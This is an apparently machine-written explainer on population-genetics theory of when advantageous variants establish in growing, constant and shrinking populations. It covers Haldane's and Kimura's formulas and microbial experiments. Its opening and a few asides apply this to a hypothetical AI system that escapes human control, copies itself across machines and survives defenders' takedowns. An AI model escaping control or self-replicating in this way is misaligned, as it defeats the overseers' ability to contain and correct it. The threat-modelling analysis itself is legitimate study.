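# Establishment of Advantageous Variants in Growing and Shrinking Populations, and in Rogue AI Populations

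## Why most advantageous variants disappear

In population genetics, a new inherited variant *establishes* when it has left enough copies that chance is no longer likely to wipe it out. Most new variants never establish, including most of those that help their carriers multiply. Biologists worked out why in the 1920s for genes, but the mathematics applies to anything that copies itself, passes on its differences and sometimes vanishes.

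Suppose an AI system escapes human control, its copies multiply quickly across whatever machines they can reach, and defenders then hunt them down. Occasionally, a copy appears that is slightly better at copying itself. Such a variant may have the best chance of founding a lasting line during the early spread, when there is room for every copy, but more new variants should arise at the peak, when far more copies exist. This population is hypothetical, so predictions about it have to start from what geneticists know about genes.

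A *variant* is a version of a replicator that differs from the common version in a way its copies inherit. It is *advantageous* if its carriers leave more copies on average than the common version does (geneticists call this a "beneficial mutation"). The *selection coefficient*, s, measures the advantage. If s = 0.01, carriers leave 1% more offspring per generation on average. A generation is the average time it takes for offspring to replace their parents. N is the number of individuals alive at a given moment, and r is the growth rate of N per generation, which is negative when the population shrinks. The classic calculations assume that the population size is constant (r = 0).

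*Genetic drift* is change in a variant's numbers caused by chance in who reproduces and who dies. The statistician Ronald Fisher studied drift in a 1922 paper, partly to rebut two Dutch biologists, Arend and Anna Hagedoorn, who thought that chance did more than selection to determine how much variation a species carries. Fisher concluded that drift reduces variation extremely slowly in a large population. But he also showed in the same paper that even a favorable variant has a substantial chance of disappearing while it is new, however large the population (Charlesworth 2022, *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*).

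### Establishment, fixation and lock-in

A variant can succeed to different degrees. *Establishment* means escaping early chance loss, after which the variant's numbers follow its average growth. *Fixation* means that every individual in the population carries the variant. *The fixation probability of beneficial mutations* (Patwa and Wahl, 2008) defines the fixation probability as the chance that a variant's frequency eventually reaches one. In the AI case, *lock-in* means that a variant is numerous enough, and a large enough share of the population, that chance, a takedown or a later rival is unlikely to remove it.

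A variant can establish long before it becomes common. In *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection*, Michael Desai and Daniel Fisher put establishment at roughly 1/s copies. The variant then needs about ln(Ns)/s generations to make up a large fraction of the population, and about twice that long to fix. In a population of one million with s = 0.01, it establishes at around 100 copies, one ten-thousandth of the total, and then takes some 920 generations to become common. At 100 copies, a takedown that happened to hit the right machines would still eliminate it, and a stronger variant that arose later in another line might too.

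Older papers often don't distinguish clearly between establishment and fixation. The best-known result in the field is usually called the "fixation probability", although *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) notes that "invasion" or "establishment" would be more precise. The calculation assumes an infinite population, in which a variant can escape loss forever but can never take over, as the blog post *couple of notes on fixation prob. of beneficial allele* (2013) explains. Confusing the two causes real problems when someone is dismantling the population. It causes few problems in a large population of constant size, where a variant that establishes will normally go on to fix unless a competing variant interferes.

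### Haldane's calculation

J. B. S. Haldane derived this result in 1927. He built on Fisher's observation that when a variant is very rare, its carriers hardly ever compete with one another, so we can follow them and ignore the rest of the population. Mathematicians call this kind of model a *branching process*, in which each individual in every generation leaves a random number of offspring, independently of all the others. The French mathematician I. J. Bienaymé had solved the central problem in 1845 while studying the survival of family names.

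Haldane assumed that the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution, which arises when many events are possible but each is unlikely. Fisher justified this by arguing that in a large population, any given offspring has only a tiny chance of coming from any given parent. Carriers of the common version leave one offspring on average, which keeps the population size constant, while carriers of the advantageous variant leave an average of 1 + s.

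Let P be the chance that one copy of the variant still has descendants in the very distant future. Then 1 − P is the chance that its line dies out. For that to happen, every one of its offspring must found a line that dies out too. A carrier with j offspring therefore fails with probability (1 − P)^j, and a carrier with no offspring fails for certain. Otto and Whitlock (1997), in *The Probability of Fixation in Populations of Changing Size*, write this as a sum over all possible values of j, each weighted by its Poisson probability:

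1 − P = Σ exp(−(1 + s)) × (1 + s)^j / j! × (1 − P)^j

The terms in j form the power series of an exponential, exp((1 + s)(1 − P)). Multiplying by the factor in front leaves

1 − P = exp(−(1 + s)P)

P = 0 always satisfies this equation, but when s is positive there is a second solution between 0 and 1, and that one is the survival chance. No simple formula gives it exactly. To approximate it, take logarithms of both sides, expand −ln(1 − P) as P + P²/2 + P³/3 + …, divide by P and subtract 1:

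s = P/2 + P²/3 + P³/4 + …

If s is small, P must be small as well, and the terms after the first hardly count. What remains is s ≈ P/2, or

P ≈ 2s

So a variant with a 1% advantage has about a 2% chance of surviving (solving the equation numerically gives 1.97%). Out of 100 such variants, each arising once, about 98 disappear.

Most advantageous variants disappear quickly. The chance that the first carrier leaves no offspring is exp(−1.01), or 36.4%, compared with 36.8% for a variant with no advantage. The advantage therefore lowers the chance of loss in the first generation by less than half a percentage point. Running the equation forward one generation at a time gives a cumulative chance of loss of 53% after two generations and 83% after ten.

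A larger advantage makes a new variant more likely to survive, but about 80% of new variants with s = 0.1 still vanish. Charlesworth remarks that this figure often surprises students. Even a variant whose carriers leave twice as many offspring as everyone else (s = 1) disappears one time in five. The approximation 2s can't be used for an advantage this large, because it would give a survival chance of 200%, so the full equation is needed. The same applies to software, where advantages may be much larger than 1%.

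### Why some models give s and others 2s

The 2 in Haldane's formula comes from the Poisson assumption. For other patterns of reproduction, and small s, the survival chance is

P ≈ 2s / σ²

where σ² is the variance in the number of offspring one individual leaves. A Poisson distribution with a mean near 1 also has a variance near 1, which is why σ² is invisible in the original. Smith and colleagues suggest reading the expression loosely as a ratio of signal to noise: s is the signal, and the scatter in offspring number is the noise that drowns it.

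The formula comes from the branching process, but mathematicians have since proved it for finite populations under broad assumptions about reproduction. In *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* (2021), Boenkost, González Casanova and colleagues proved it for advantages that are large compared with 1/√N. Their earlier paper with the same main title (2019) covers weaker advantages, between 1/N and 1/√N. In a population of one million, the two ranges meet at about s = 0.001.

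Many models, Desai and Fisher's among them, have a survival chance of s rather than 2s. The usual case is one where individuals copy themselves and die at random moments instead of in synchronized generations. Let each individual make copies at rate b and disappear at rate d, and let Q be the chance that its line dies out. The next thing to happen is a death with probability d/(b + d), or a copying event with probability b/(b + d), after which two lines must both die out. Hence

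Q = d/(b + d) + b/(b + d) × Q²

and the solution below 1 is Q = d/b. The survival chance is 1 − d/b. With d = 1 and b = 1.01 it comes to 0.99%, or very nearly s. The general formula agrees, because the number of offspring over a lifetime now has a variance of about 2: lifespans differ, and an individual that happens to last long leaves many copies.

*Evidence for positive selection on Mycobacterium tuberculosis within patients* uses a survival chance of about 4s for bacteria, which divide in two. The formula gives the same figure if every cell divides and each daughter survives with a chance of about one half, because each cell then leaves 0, 1 or 2 offspring and the variance in offspring number falls to one half.

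| Pattern of reproduction | Variance in offspring number | Survival chance | With s = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every cell splits, half the daughters survive | 1/2 | 4s | 4% |
| Poisson (Haldane) | 1 | 2s | 2% |
| Copying and death at random moments | 2 | s | 1% |

None of these answers is right in general, and a twofold difference between two papers may reflect only different assumptions about how individuals reproduce. The variance can also be far larger than in any of these cases. If a variant's carriers leave 101 offspring one time in a hundred and otherwise none, the mean is 1.01, the same 1% advantage as before, but the variance is about 100 and the survival chance drops to roughly 1 in 5,000. A program that seldom finds a way onto new machines, but fills a whole data center when it does, would spread in roughly this pattern.

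A line's chance of survival and its growth rate depend differently on the birth rate b and the death rate d. Doubling both rates leaves the chance of survival, 1 − d/b, unchanged, but doubles b − d, the rate at which a surviving line grows.

### The first few hundred copies

A branching process assumes that carriers do not compete with one another, which eventually becomes false if the variant keeps spreading through the population. The method still works because, by the time competition matters, the variant has so many carriers that it is unlikely to be lost by chance.

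If one copy's line dies out with probability 1 − P, then the lines of n independent copies all die out with probability (1 − P)^n. For Haldane's variant with s = 0.01, a single copy's line has a 98% chance of dying out. The chance that every line dies out is 14% for 100 copies, about 2% for 200, and about 0.25% for 300. In a population of one million, 300 copies are 0.03% of the total, so carriers rarely meet each other and treating them as independent introduces very little error.

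*Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes* (Bürger, 2026) derives an upper limit on how long a new variant stays at serious risk. For s = 0.01 and Poisson-distributed offspring numbers, the formula implies that after about 240 generations the share of variants still present is within 10% of the share that will survive forever. A variant takes several times longer to spread to high frequency.

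Lines that survive the early generations tend to have been lucky as well as better. Fisher calculated that a variant with no advantage has only a 2% chance of lasting 100 generations, but that those that last have 50 copies on average. This is because the average over all lines, including extinct ones, stays at one copy, so the surviving 2% must average 50. An advantageous variant also survives its early generations largely by luck, and its advantage becomes the main influence on its growth only once it has enough carriers for their luck to average out.

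### Small populations and Kimura's formula

All of this assumes that the population is much larger than 1/s, the number of copies at which a variant establishes. In a population of ten, a variant with s = 0.01 will fix or vanish long before its advantage has much effect.

The Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura dealt with this case by a different method. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, treated the variant's frequency as a quantity that moves continuously between 0 and 1, pushed upward by selection and jostled by drift, much as physicists treat a particle diffusing in a liquid. For individuals that inherit from a single parent, Joshi, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context*, give his result for one new copy as

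P = (1 − exp(−2sNₑ/N)) / (1 − exp(−2sNₑ))

Nₑ is the *effective population size*, the size of an idealized population with the same amount of drift, and is nearly always smaller than N. (Kimura's version is for organisms with two copies of each gene, so many textbooks have a 4 where this formula has a 2.) When s is far below 1/Nₑ, drift outweighs selection and P approaches 1/N, the chance that a given individual's line takes over by luck alone. When s is far above 1/Nₑ, P approaches 2sNₑ/N, which equals Haldane's 2s if Nₑ equals N.

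Taking Nₑ equal to N and s = 0.01, the formula gives a fixation probability of 10.9% in a population of ten, compared with 10% for a variant with no advantage. In a population of 100 it gives 2.29%, compared with 1% without the advantage. Otto and Whitlock simulated that second case a million times and observed 2.27%. In populations of 1,000 or more, the probability is about 2%, which is Haldane's value. The chance is higher in small populations only because the variant needs fewer copies to become fixed, such as ten in a population of ten.

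Kimura's formula also covers harmful variants, which a branching process treats as certain to disappear. In Otto and Whitlock's simulations of 100 individuals, a variant with a 1% disadvantage still fixed about 0.3% of the time. For an escaped AI system, the formula would matter when only a handful of copies existed, either at the very start or after a takedown.

Both methods assume that s is constant, but Kimura considered an advantage that varies at random from one generation to the next. If the variance of this advantage is more than twice its average, the variant can vanish even from a very large population, and even after it has become fairly common. The rule that the first few hundred copies determine a variant's fate therefore holds only when conditions are reasonably steady.

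Both also assume that the variant does not affect the population size N. Joshi and colleagues let the variant change N, for instance by opening up resources that all individuals share. They found that its fixation probability can then rise well above 2s in populations of intermediate size, but returns to 2s in very large ones.

Populations also change size for reasons unrelated to the variant. In his 1930 book, *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection*, Fisher suggested that an advantageous variant should have a better chance of surviving in a growing population, where carriers leave more offspring on average, and a worse chance in a shrinking one. Otto and Whitlock credit him with being the first to suggest this.

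## How growth raises a new variant's chance of survival

Kojima and Kelleher confirmed Fisher's suggestion numerically in 1962. In 1967, W. J. Ewens expressed it as an equation. He applied the equation to a population that cycles through a fixed sequence of sizes and to one that grows and then stays constant, according to the summary in *Fixation probability of a beneficial mutation conferring decreased generation time*. Otto and Whitlock later solved it for several other kinds of growth.

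### Haldane's equation in a changing population

If a population has N(t) individuals in generation t and N(t+1) in the next, the average individual leaves N(t+1)/N(t) offspring, compared with one in a population of constant size. A carrier of the variant leaves an average of (1 + s)N(t+1)/N(t).

Let P(t) be the survival chance of one copy of the variant alive in generation t. Its offspring live in generation t + 1, so Haldane's argument now gives

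1 − P(t) = exp(−(1 + s) × N(t+1)/N(t) × P(t+1))

If N never changes, the ratio is 1, P(t) equals P(t+1), and this is Haldane's original equation.

One has to solve the equation backward in time, because a variant's chance of survival in each generation depends on its chance in the next. A variant therefore benefits from growth that happens after it appears. Otto and Whitlock illustrate this with a population that doubles once and otherwise stays constant. A variant that appears in the generation just before the doubling has twice the usual chance of surviving. For variants that appeared earlier, the gain shrinks at rate s per generation. If s = 0.01, their formula gives a gain of 83% for a variant that appeared ten generations before the doubling and 23% for one that appeared 100 generations before. If s = 0.1, the gain is 23% at ten generations. Later growth makes little difference to a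 variant with a large advantage, because it quickly either dies out or becomes common enough to be safe from chance loss.

### Steady exponential growth

Suppose the population grows by the same fraction r in every generation. Then N(t+1)/N(t) is always 1 + r, and a carrier leaves (1 + s)(1 + r) offspring on average. Multiplied out, that is 1 + s + r + sr, and the last term is negligible when s and r are both small. The result is Haldane's equation with s + r in place of s, so

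P ≈ 2(s + r)

For a rare variant, growth of the whole population works like an extra advantage of size r. The effect in any one generation is small. With s = 0.01, growth of 1% per generation lowers the chance that the first carrier leaves no offspring from 36.4% to 36.1%. But these small differences recur in every generation while the variant is rare, and together they double its chance of surviving.

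Otto and Whitlock solved the full equation numerically for several combinations of s and r. In the table below, the column for a constant population comes from Haldane's equation.

| Advantage (s) | Constant population | r = 0.001 | r = 0.01 | Factor 1 + r/s at r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0020 | 0.0040 | 0.0217 | 11 |
| 0.005 | 0.0099 | 0.0119 | 0.0295 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 0.0197 | 0.0217 | 0.0391 | 2 |
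| 0.05 | 0.0937 | 0.0955 | 0.1118 | 1.2 |

For s = 0.01, the approximation gives 0.022 and 0.040, close to the exact values of 0.0217 and 0.0391. It overestimates more as s and r increase.

The last column is the ratio of 2(s + r) to 2s, which simplifies to 1 + r/s. Growth therefore raises the survival chance proportionally more for variants with weaker advantages. Growth of 1% per generation multiplies the chance by 11 for a variant with a 0.1% advantage, but by only 1.2 for one with a 5% advantage. The absolute gain is close to two percentage points for every variant in the table, and a variant with no advantage also gains two points.

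### As the population fills its space

No population can grow exponentially forever. The standard model of growth that runs out of room is *logistic growth*, in which the growth rate falls in a straight line as the population fills up. At size N it is r(1 − N/K), where K is the *carrying capacity*, the size at which growth stops, and r is now the growth rate of a population that is still very small. For this case Otto and Whitlock obtained

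P ≈ 2sK(s + r) / (sK + rN)

where N is the population size when the variant appears. When N is tiny compared with K, the term rN drops out and P is 2(s + r), the exponential result. When N equals K, the s + r terms cancel and P is 2s. Kimura and Ohta had studied logistic growth in 1974 by Kimura's diffusion method, and Otto and Whitlock showed that their model leads to the same formula. It is accurate as long as s and r are below about 0.1.

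The formula is easier to read upside down:

1/P = (1 − N/K) × 1/(2(s + r)) + (N/K) × 1/(2s)

On average, it takes 1/P new variants to get one that survives. With s = 0.01 and r = 0.1, this number rises linearly with N/K, from 4.5 in a nearly empty environment to 50 in a full one. At half capacity it is about 27, which means a survival chance of 3.7%. The population is still growing by 5% per generation then, but most of the benefit of growth is gone because the population can only double once more.

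The table gives the survival chance from this formula for r = 0.1.

| Size when the variant appears | s = 0.001 | s = 0.01 | s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly empty | 20% | 22% | 30% |
| 1% of K | 10% | 20% | 29% |
| 10% of K | 1.8% | 11% | 25% |
| 50% of K | 0.4% | 3.7% | 15% |
| Full | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |

The survival chance falls to half its maximum when N reaches (s/r)K. With r = 0.1, this is a tenth of capacity for s = 0.01 and a hundredth for s = 0.001. Weak variants benefit most from growth, but they lose that benefit earliest because they stay at risk for longer and growth is more likely to end while they are still rare.

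A variant can get most of the benefit of growth for establishment even if growth ends long before the variant fixes. This limits a concern that Joshi and colleagues raise about models of this type, that spells of growth may be short compared with the time to fixation. A variant with s = 0.01 gets about half of the possible benefit if the population has yet to expand tenfold, and about nine-tenths if it has yet to expand a hundredfold. At r = 0.1, even the hundredfold expansion takes less than a hundred generations, while fixation in a large population takes many hundreds. The concern is more serious for very weak variants, which need an expansion of a hundredfold or more to get half of the benefit.

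The same paper compares growth from outside causes with growth that the variant itself causes. Joshi and colleagues matched the two for starting size and for the increase in the first step. The variant that caused the growth was at most about 0.3 times as likely to fix as a variant in an exponentially growing population. Growth from outside causes continues through a run of bad luck for the variant, whereas growth that the variant causes stalls as soon as carriers start to disappear.

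### When few individuals die

Haldane's Poisson assumption implies frequent reproductive failure. Even in a population that doubles every generation, 13.5% of individuals would leave no offspring, and a line with no advantage would die out about one time in five. Many replicators fail much less often. For example, bacteria in fresh food divide repeatedly, and hardly any cells die.

The birth-death model, with copying at rate b and removal at rate d, handles such cases better. It gives a new variant a survival chance of P = 1 − d/b, which is exact for constant rates when b is larger than d, even if the variant's advantage is large or growth is fast. All the populations in the next table grow at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time, and in each one the variant's copying rate is 0.01 higher than the common version's.

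| Copying rate (b) | Removal rate (d) | Common version survives | Variant survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.0 | 9.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 50% | 52% |
| 0.11 | 0.01 | 91% | 92% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

With no deaths, every line survives, whether or not it has an advantage. Alexander (2023), in *Quantifying stochastic establishment of mutants in microbial adaptation*, concludes that microbiologists cannot predict establishment from a measured growth rate. Two strains can have the same net growth rate even if one has many divisions and many deaths and the other has few of both, and the strain with more deaths is more likely to be lost.

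*Antibiotic-induced population fluctuations and stochastic clearance of bacteria* reports microscope observations that agree with this. Single cells grew into tiny colonies, which all grew alike without antibiotics. Under low doses of drugs that slow bacteria without killing them, the colonies grew more slowly but still alike. The paper attributes large random differences between colonies to drugs that kill. So the uncertainty in a young line's fate comes mainly from deaths, and slow growth by itself adds little.

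A new variant's chance of survival also depends on how crowding stops growth. *On the Fixation Process of a Beneficial Mutation in a Variable Environment* (Uecker and Hermisson, 2011) compared logistic populations in which crowding lowers the birth rate with others in which it raises the death rate. Both kinds of population follow the same growth curve, but new variants survive less often when crowding raises the death rate. The difference is small when growth is slow and larger when growth is fast. For example, suppose that individuals copy themselves at rate 2 and disappear at rate 1 while space is plentiful, and that a variant has s = 0.1. In a nearly empty environment, the paper's formulas give a survival chance of 52% in both cases. At half capacity, the chance is 15% if crowding reduces copying and 9% if it increases removal. At full capacity, the figures are 9% and 5%.

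### Growth followed by a cull

In laboratory evolution, experimenters often let microbes grow in a flask, then transfer a small sample to fresh food and discard the rest, so the deaths happen all at once. *The Repertoire and Dynamics of Evolutionary Adaptations to Controlled Nutrient-Limited Environments*, a study of evolving yeast, describes an initial phase in which the population doubles every generation and advantageous mutations are very unlikely to disappear by chance. Mutations are more likely to be lost at the transfers. Wahl, Gerrish and Saika-Voivod (2002), in *Evaluating the impact of population bottlenecks in experimental evolution*, concluded that these repeated reductions in population size lower the chance that an advantageous mutation will fix.

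A variant's chance of survival then depends on when in the cycle it appears. *Frequent, infinitesimal bottlenecks maximize the rate of microbial adaptation* models growth as births without deaths, after which each cell has a fixed chance D of getting into the next flask. If a variant arises when the population still has to grow by a factor of G, it will have G copies on average by the time of the transfer. In this model, the chance that at least one copy gets into the next flask is DG/(DG + 1 − D). This formula neglects the variant's advantage over a single cycle.

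With D = 1%, the population grows a hundredfold between transfers. A variant that arises at the start of growth has a 50% chance of surviving the next transfer. The chance falls to 9% for a variant that arises halfway, with tenfold growth still to come, and to 1% for one that arises at the end. However, more variants arise late, when there are more cells to produce them.

Wahl and Zhu (2015), in *Survival Probability of Beneficial Mutations in Bacterial Batch Culture*, modeled this cycle in more detail. They distinguished mutations by how they help a bacterium, such as by making it start growing sooner after a transfer, divide faster, die less or change when it stops growing. They found that a mutation's chance of survival can be extremely sensitive to the type of benefit. The study is theoretical, so it predicts the effects of timing but doesn't measure them.

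### Survival and fixation under growth

So far, growth seems to weaken selection by giving advantageous, neutral and harmful variants similar chances of survival. At r = 0.1, the approximation 2(s + r) gives a survival chance of 0.22 for an advantageous variant (s = 0.01), 0.20 for a neutral one (s = 0) and 0.18 for a harmful one (s = −0.01). Solving the full equation gives 0.193, 0.176 and 0.159. In a large population of constant size, the same advantageous variant has a survival chance of 0.02, and the other two are certain to vanish eventually.

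Yet Otto and Whitlock conclude that selection is more effective in growing populations, where advantageous variants fix more often and harmful ones less often. Their conclusion and the previous statement are both correct, because theirs is about which line eventually takes over after the expansion ends, while the previous one is about whether a line still exists during the expansion.

Consider one new copy of a variant in a population of 100. To find its chance of eventual fixation, Otto and Whitlock put an adjusted population size into Kimura's formula. For logistic growth the adjusted size is

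Nₑ = NK(s + r) / (sK + rN)

For a harmful variant, this expression uses the absolute value of s. If the population of 100 grows at r = 0.1 toward a capacity of 10,000 and s = 0.01, Nₑ is 1,000. Kimura's formula then gives a fixation probability of 18%, about eight times the probability in a population that stays at 100.

| Variant | Stays at 100 | Grows to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| s = 0.01 | 2.3% | 18% |
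| s = 0 | 1% | 1% |
| s = −0.01 | 0.3% | practically 0 |

Suppose first that none of the 100 founding lines has an advantage. Each then has a nearly 18% chance of surviving the expansion, so about 18 lines remain when the population levels off at 10,000, with around 550 copies each on average. Over the next thousands of generations, drift removes all but one. Each founding line's chance of being the last one left is therefore about 18% times one in 18, or 1%. Growth cannot change that figure, because exactly one of the 100 equivalent lines must eventually take over.

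If one founder has a 1% advantage, its line survives the expansion only slightly more often than the others. But if the line survives, it has several hundred copies in a population large enough for selection to work. The chance that the descendants of 500 such copies all die out is only about 1 in 25,000, so nearly every advantageous line that survives the expansion goes on to fix. A harmful line survives the expansion almost as often as a neutral one, but then steadily declines. In the constant population of 100, no line can build up enough copies for a 1% difference to outweigh chance.

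Even a single doubling of the population noticeably raises an advantageous variant's chance of fixing and lowers a harmful one's. Otto and Whitlock simulated a population growing from 100 to 200 at r = 0.1, with a million runs for each kind of variant. The advantageous variant fixed in 3.64% of runs, up from 2.27% without growth, and the harmful one in 0.085%, down from 0.30%.

Population growth does not make an advantageous variant become common sooner. Uecker and Hermisson show that a change in the population's growth rate and an equal change in the variant's advantage have the same effect on survival, but not on how quickly the variant becomes common. In the first table in this section, for example, a variant with s = 0.001 in a population growing at r = 0.01 has the same survival chance, 0.0217, as a variant with s = 0.01 in a population growing at r = 0.001. But the ratio of carriers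 to non-carriers grows at a rate that depends only on s, so a tenfold increase takes about 2,300 generations for the first variant and about 230 for the second.

Uecker and Hermisson found that a line that survives goes on to grow as if it had started from about 1/P copies instead of one, where P is its chance of survival. This is because survivors tend to have been lucky early on. If P is 2%, this head start averages 50 copies. If growth raises P to 20%, more lines survive, but their head start averages only five copies.

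In a population that grows without limit, a variant may never reach fixation, because neither version need ever die out. Uecker and Hermisson therefore exclude such populations from their calculation. A variant there can survive permanently and still remain a tiny minority for a very long time.

### Laboratory measurements

The theory is a century old, but for most of that time nobody had measured the survival of single lines. Alexander attributes this partly to microbiologists' habit of working with huge populations, in which the fate of one cell is invisible, and of treating differences between replicates as a fault in the experiment. Measuring a survival chance requires hundreds of replicates, whose outcomes are expected to differ.

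Chelo and colleagues (2013), in *An experimental test on the probability of extinction of new genetic variants*, introduced small numbers of one inbred line of the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* into populations of another. Advantageous variants went extinct less often when they started with more copies, as expected if each copy's descendants survive or die out independently, and harmful variants went extinct more often than advantageous ones. Variants that had already reached an intermediate frequency sometimes persisted alongside the other type instead of fixing or disappearing, so escaping early loss did not reliably lead to fixation in these worms.

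Gifford, de Visser and Wahl (2012), in *Model and test in a fungus*, introduced eleven adapted strains of the mold *Aspergillus nidulans* into populations of the ancestral type at several densities. Strains with a larger advantage survived more often, and all strains did worse when the ancestral type was denser. A model based on how the fungus spreads over a surface correctly predicted the survival chance for most of the strains. The density result is related to growth because a strain with fewer neighbors has more open ground to expand into. But Gifford and colleagues varied crowding, which affects more than a colony's growth rate.

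The most detailed numbers come from bacteria. In *Stochastic bacterial population dynamics restrict the establishment of antibiotic resistance*, Alexander and MacLean (2020) tested a streptomycin-resistant strain of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a common cause of hospital infections. They diluted a culture until each small well of a plate received about one to three cells on average, added the antibiotic streptomycin at various doses, and checked for visible growth over three days. The number of cells per well varied at random, so they had to infer a single cell's chance of survival from the fraction of wells that stayed clear. If wells receive m cells on average and each cell founds a lasting line with probability p, that fraction should be exp(−mp).

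Doses here are fractions of the *minimum inhibitory concentration*, the lowest dose that stops growth in a standard test, which here starts with about 100,000 cells. Streptomycin had no detectable effect on survival at up to 1/32 of that concentration. At 1/16, a cell's chance of founding a line fell to between 55% and 73% of its chance without the drug, and at 1/8 it fell to between 3% and 5%. The chance fell similarly for a second strain, resistant to the antibiotic meropenem. It was about 5% at 1/8 of that strain's own minimum inhibitory concentration, and no cells survived at 1/4.

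Deaths seem to explain the drop. After seven hours, more than 20% of cells were dead in cultures with streptomycin at 1/8 of the inhibitory concentration, compared with 3–4% without the drug. This count covers only one point in time and misses cells that had already burst, so it does not give values of b and d for the formula. The experiments also do not show how many lines survive in good conditions, because Alexander and MacLean measured every survival chance relative to the chance without the drug.

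They also tested the branching-process assumption that lines live or die independently. They varied the number of starting cells about a thousandfold, and a single survival chance per cell fitted the results at each dose. Another of their runs, at 1/8 of the inhibitory concentration, fits less well. With a survival chance of 3–5% per cell, at least 57 of the 60 cultures started with about 100 cells should have grown, but only 15 did. Survival falls so steeply between 1/16 and 1/8 of the inhibitory concentration that a slight difference in conditions might account for this.

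When Alexander and MacLean added a large population of ordinary, drug-sensitive bacteria, the resistant cells' survival depended on the dose of streptomycin. Without the drug, no resistant line established, because the resistant cells competed less well. At 1/8 of the inhibitory concentration, a dense sensitive population raised the resistant cells' chance of survival from near zero to 65%, perhaps because the sensitive cells absorbed some of the drug. A rare variant's death rate can therefore depend on the population around it, even while the variant's carriers are too few to affect one another.

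*Stochastic establishment of β-lactam-resistant Escherichia coli mutants reveals conditions for collective resistance* (Saebelfeld, Das and colleagues, 2022) extended such measurements to four strains of *E. coli* exposed to a β-lactam antibiotic. Doses well below the inhibitory concentration again reduced establishment substantially, especially in the most resistant strains, and the pattern was similar in liquid and on solid agar.

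None of these experiments varied the whole population's growth rate while holding the variant's advantage fixed, so none tested 2(s + r) directly. The antibiotic experiments come closest. In theory, a rare line's survival depends on its own birth and death rates, whatever their cause, and a higher antibiotic dose makes those rates less favorable. Survival fell steeply as the dose rose, which supports the model behind the formula but does not separate the effect of r from that of s.

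A direct test would need a population that grows steadily at a chosen rate and in which individuals die often, since otherwise nearly every line would survive and there would be little to measure. To distinguish a survival chance of 2% from one of 4% with confidence, an experimenter would need more than a thousand single founders at each growth rate.

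## How decline lowers that chance, and which variants survive it

The approximation P ≈ 2(s + r) also works for a shrinking population, where r is negative. If a population shrinks by 1% per generation, r is −0.01, and a variant with s = 0.05 has a survival chance of about 8%. Otto and Whitlock solved the full equation and got 7.5%, compared with 9.4% at constant size.

A variant with s = 0.01 has no chance of establishing in the same population. Its carriers leave 1.01 × 0.99 = 0.9999 offspring on average, and a line that averages less than one offspring per individual always dies out eventually. So a variant can establish during a steady decline only if its advantage is larger than the rate of decline.

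| Advantage (s) | Constant population | r = −0.001 | r = −0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0020 | none | none |
| 0.005 | 0.0099 | 0.0079 | none |
| 0.01 | 0.0197 | 0.0178 | none |
| 0.05 | 0.0937 | 0.0919 | 0.0750 |

When a population shrinks by 1% per generation, a variant's chance of survival falls by about two percentage points. That lowers the chance from about 10% to 8% for a variant with a 5% advantage, and from about 2% to roughly zero for one with a 1% advantage.

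A doomed variant can still increase its share of the population, so a rising share doesn't mean the variant will survive. Suppose 100 of 10,000 individuals carry a variant with s = 0.01, and the common version shrinks by 2% per generation. After 230 generations, carriers have gone from 1% of the population to 9%, but only about ten are left.

As with growth, the cause of the decline also matters. Uecker and Hermisson's formulas cover a population shrinking back to its carrying capacity after overshooting it, under either of their two kinds of crowding. With the rates from the earlier example (copying at 2 and removal at 1 when space is plentiful, s = 0.1), a new variant's survival chance at twice the carrying capacity is 5% if crowding slows copying and 2.5% if it increases removal.

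### Declines that level off

Many declines stop before the population reaches zero. Otto and Whitlock's logistic formula covers a population that starts above its carrying capacity and shrinks toward it. In one of their examples, a population falls from 10,000 to a capacity of 1,000, and both s and r (again the growth rate the population would have in an almost empty environment) are 0.01. A variant that appears at the start has a 0.36% chance of surviving. The chance rises to 1.3% for a variant that appears when 2,000 individuals remain, and to the usual 2% once the population has leveled off.

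The *establishment flux* is the number of new variants per generation that will go on to establish. It equals N × U × P, where U, the *variation rate*, is the chance that a new copy carries a new advantageous variant. If U is 0.0001, a steady population of 10,000 produces one advantageous variant per generation, and one in 50 establishes, so there is one establishment every 50 generations. When a population of 10,000 begins to decline, it still produces one variant per generation, but only one establishes every 275 generations. In a steady population of 1,000, one would establish every 500 generations. The declining population's flux is therefore closer to the small population's than to the steady large population's, even before it has shrunk. Otto and Whitlock conclude that a declining population adapts at a rate set more by its lowest future size than by its current one.

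Harmful variants are more likely to fix when a population shrinks. Otto and Whitlock simulated a population of 100 that halved ten generations after a single copy of a variant appeared. A variant with a 1% advantage fixed in 1.64% of runs, compared with 2.27% without the halving. A variant with a 1% disadvantage fixed in 0.57% of runs, nearly double the 0.30% at constant size. Chance has more influence relative to a 1% difference in a smaller population, so both rates move toward that of a variant with no advantage or disadvantage.

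These numbers apply to small populations that level off instead of dying out. In a large population, a harmful variant still has practically no chance of fixing. But once a population is small, harmful variants can fix and shrink it further, which lets more of them fix. Lynch and Gabriel described this in 1990 as *mutational meltdown*, and Otto and Whitlock suggest that it happens partly because harmful variants fix more easily during decline.

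### One sudden reduction

Suppose a cull removes 99% of a population at random, and the population then stays at its new size. A variant with a single copy just before the cull has a 1% chance of surviving it, and if it survives, it has the usual chance of establishing. Its chance of establishing is therefore 1% of what it would have been without the cull. More generally, a single copy's chance is multiplied by the fraction of the population that survives.

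Variants that arose earlier have had time to multiply, so the cull hurts them less. By Otto and Whitlock's equation, a variant that appears T generations before this cull has its usual chance multiplied by

1 / (1 + 99 × exp(−sT))

For a variant with s = 0.01 that appears 100 generations before the cull, the multiplier is only 2.7%. It reaches one half if the variant appears about 460 generations before the cull, or 46 generations if s = 0.1. A severe cull therefore removes most of the weak variants that appeared over a long period before it, including many that would have established without it.

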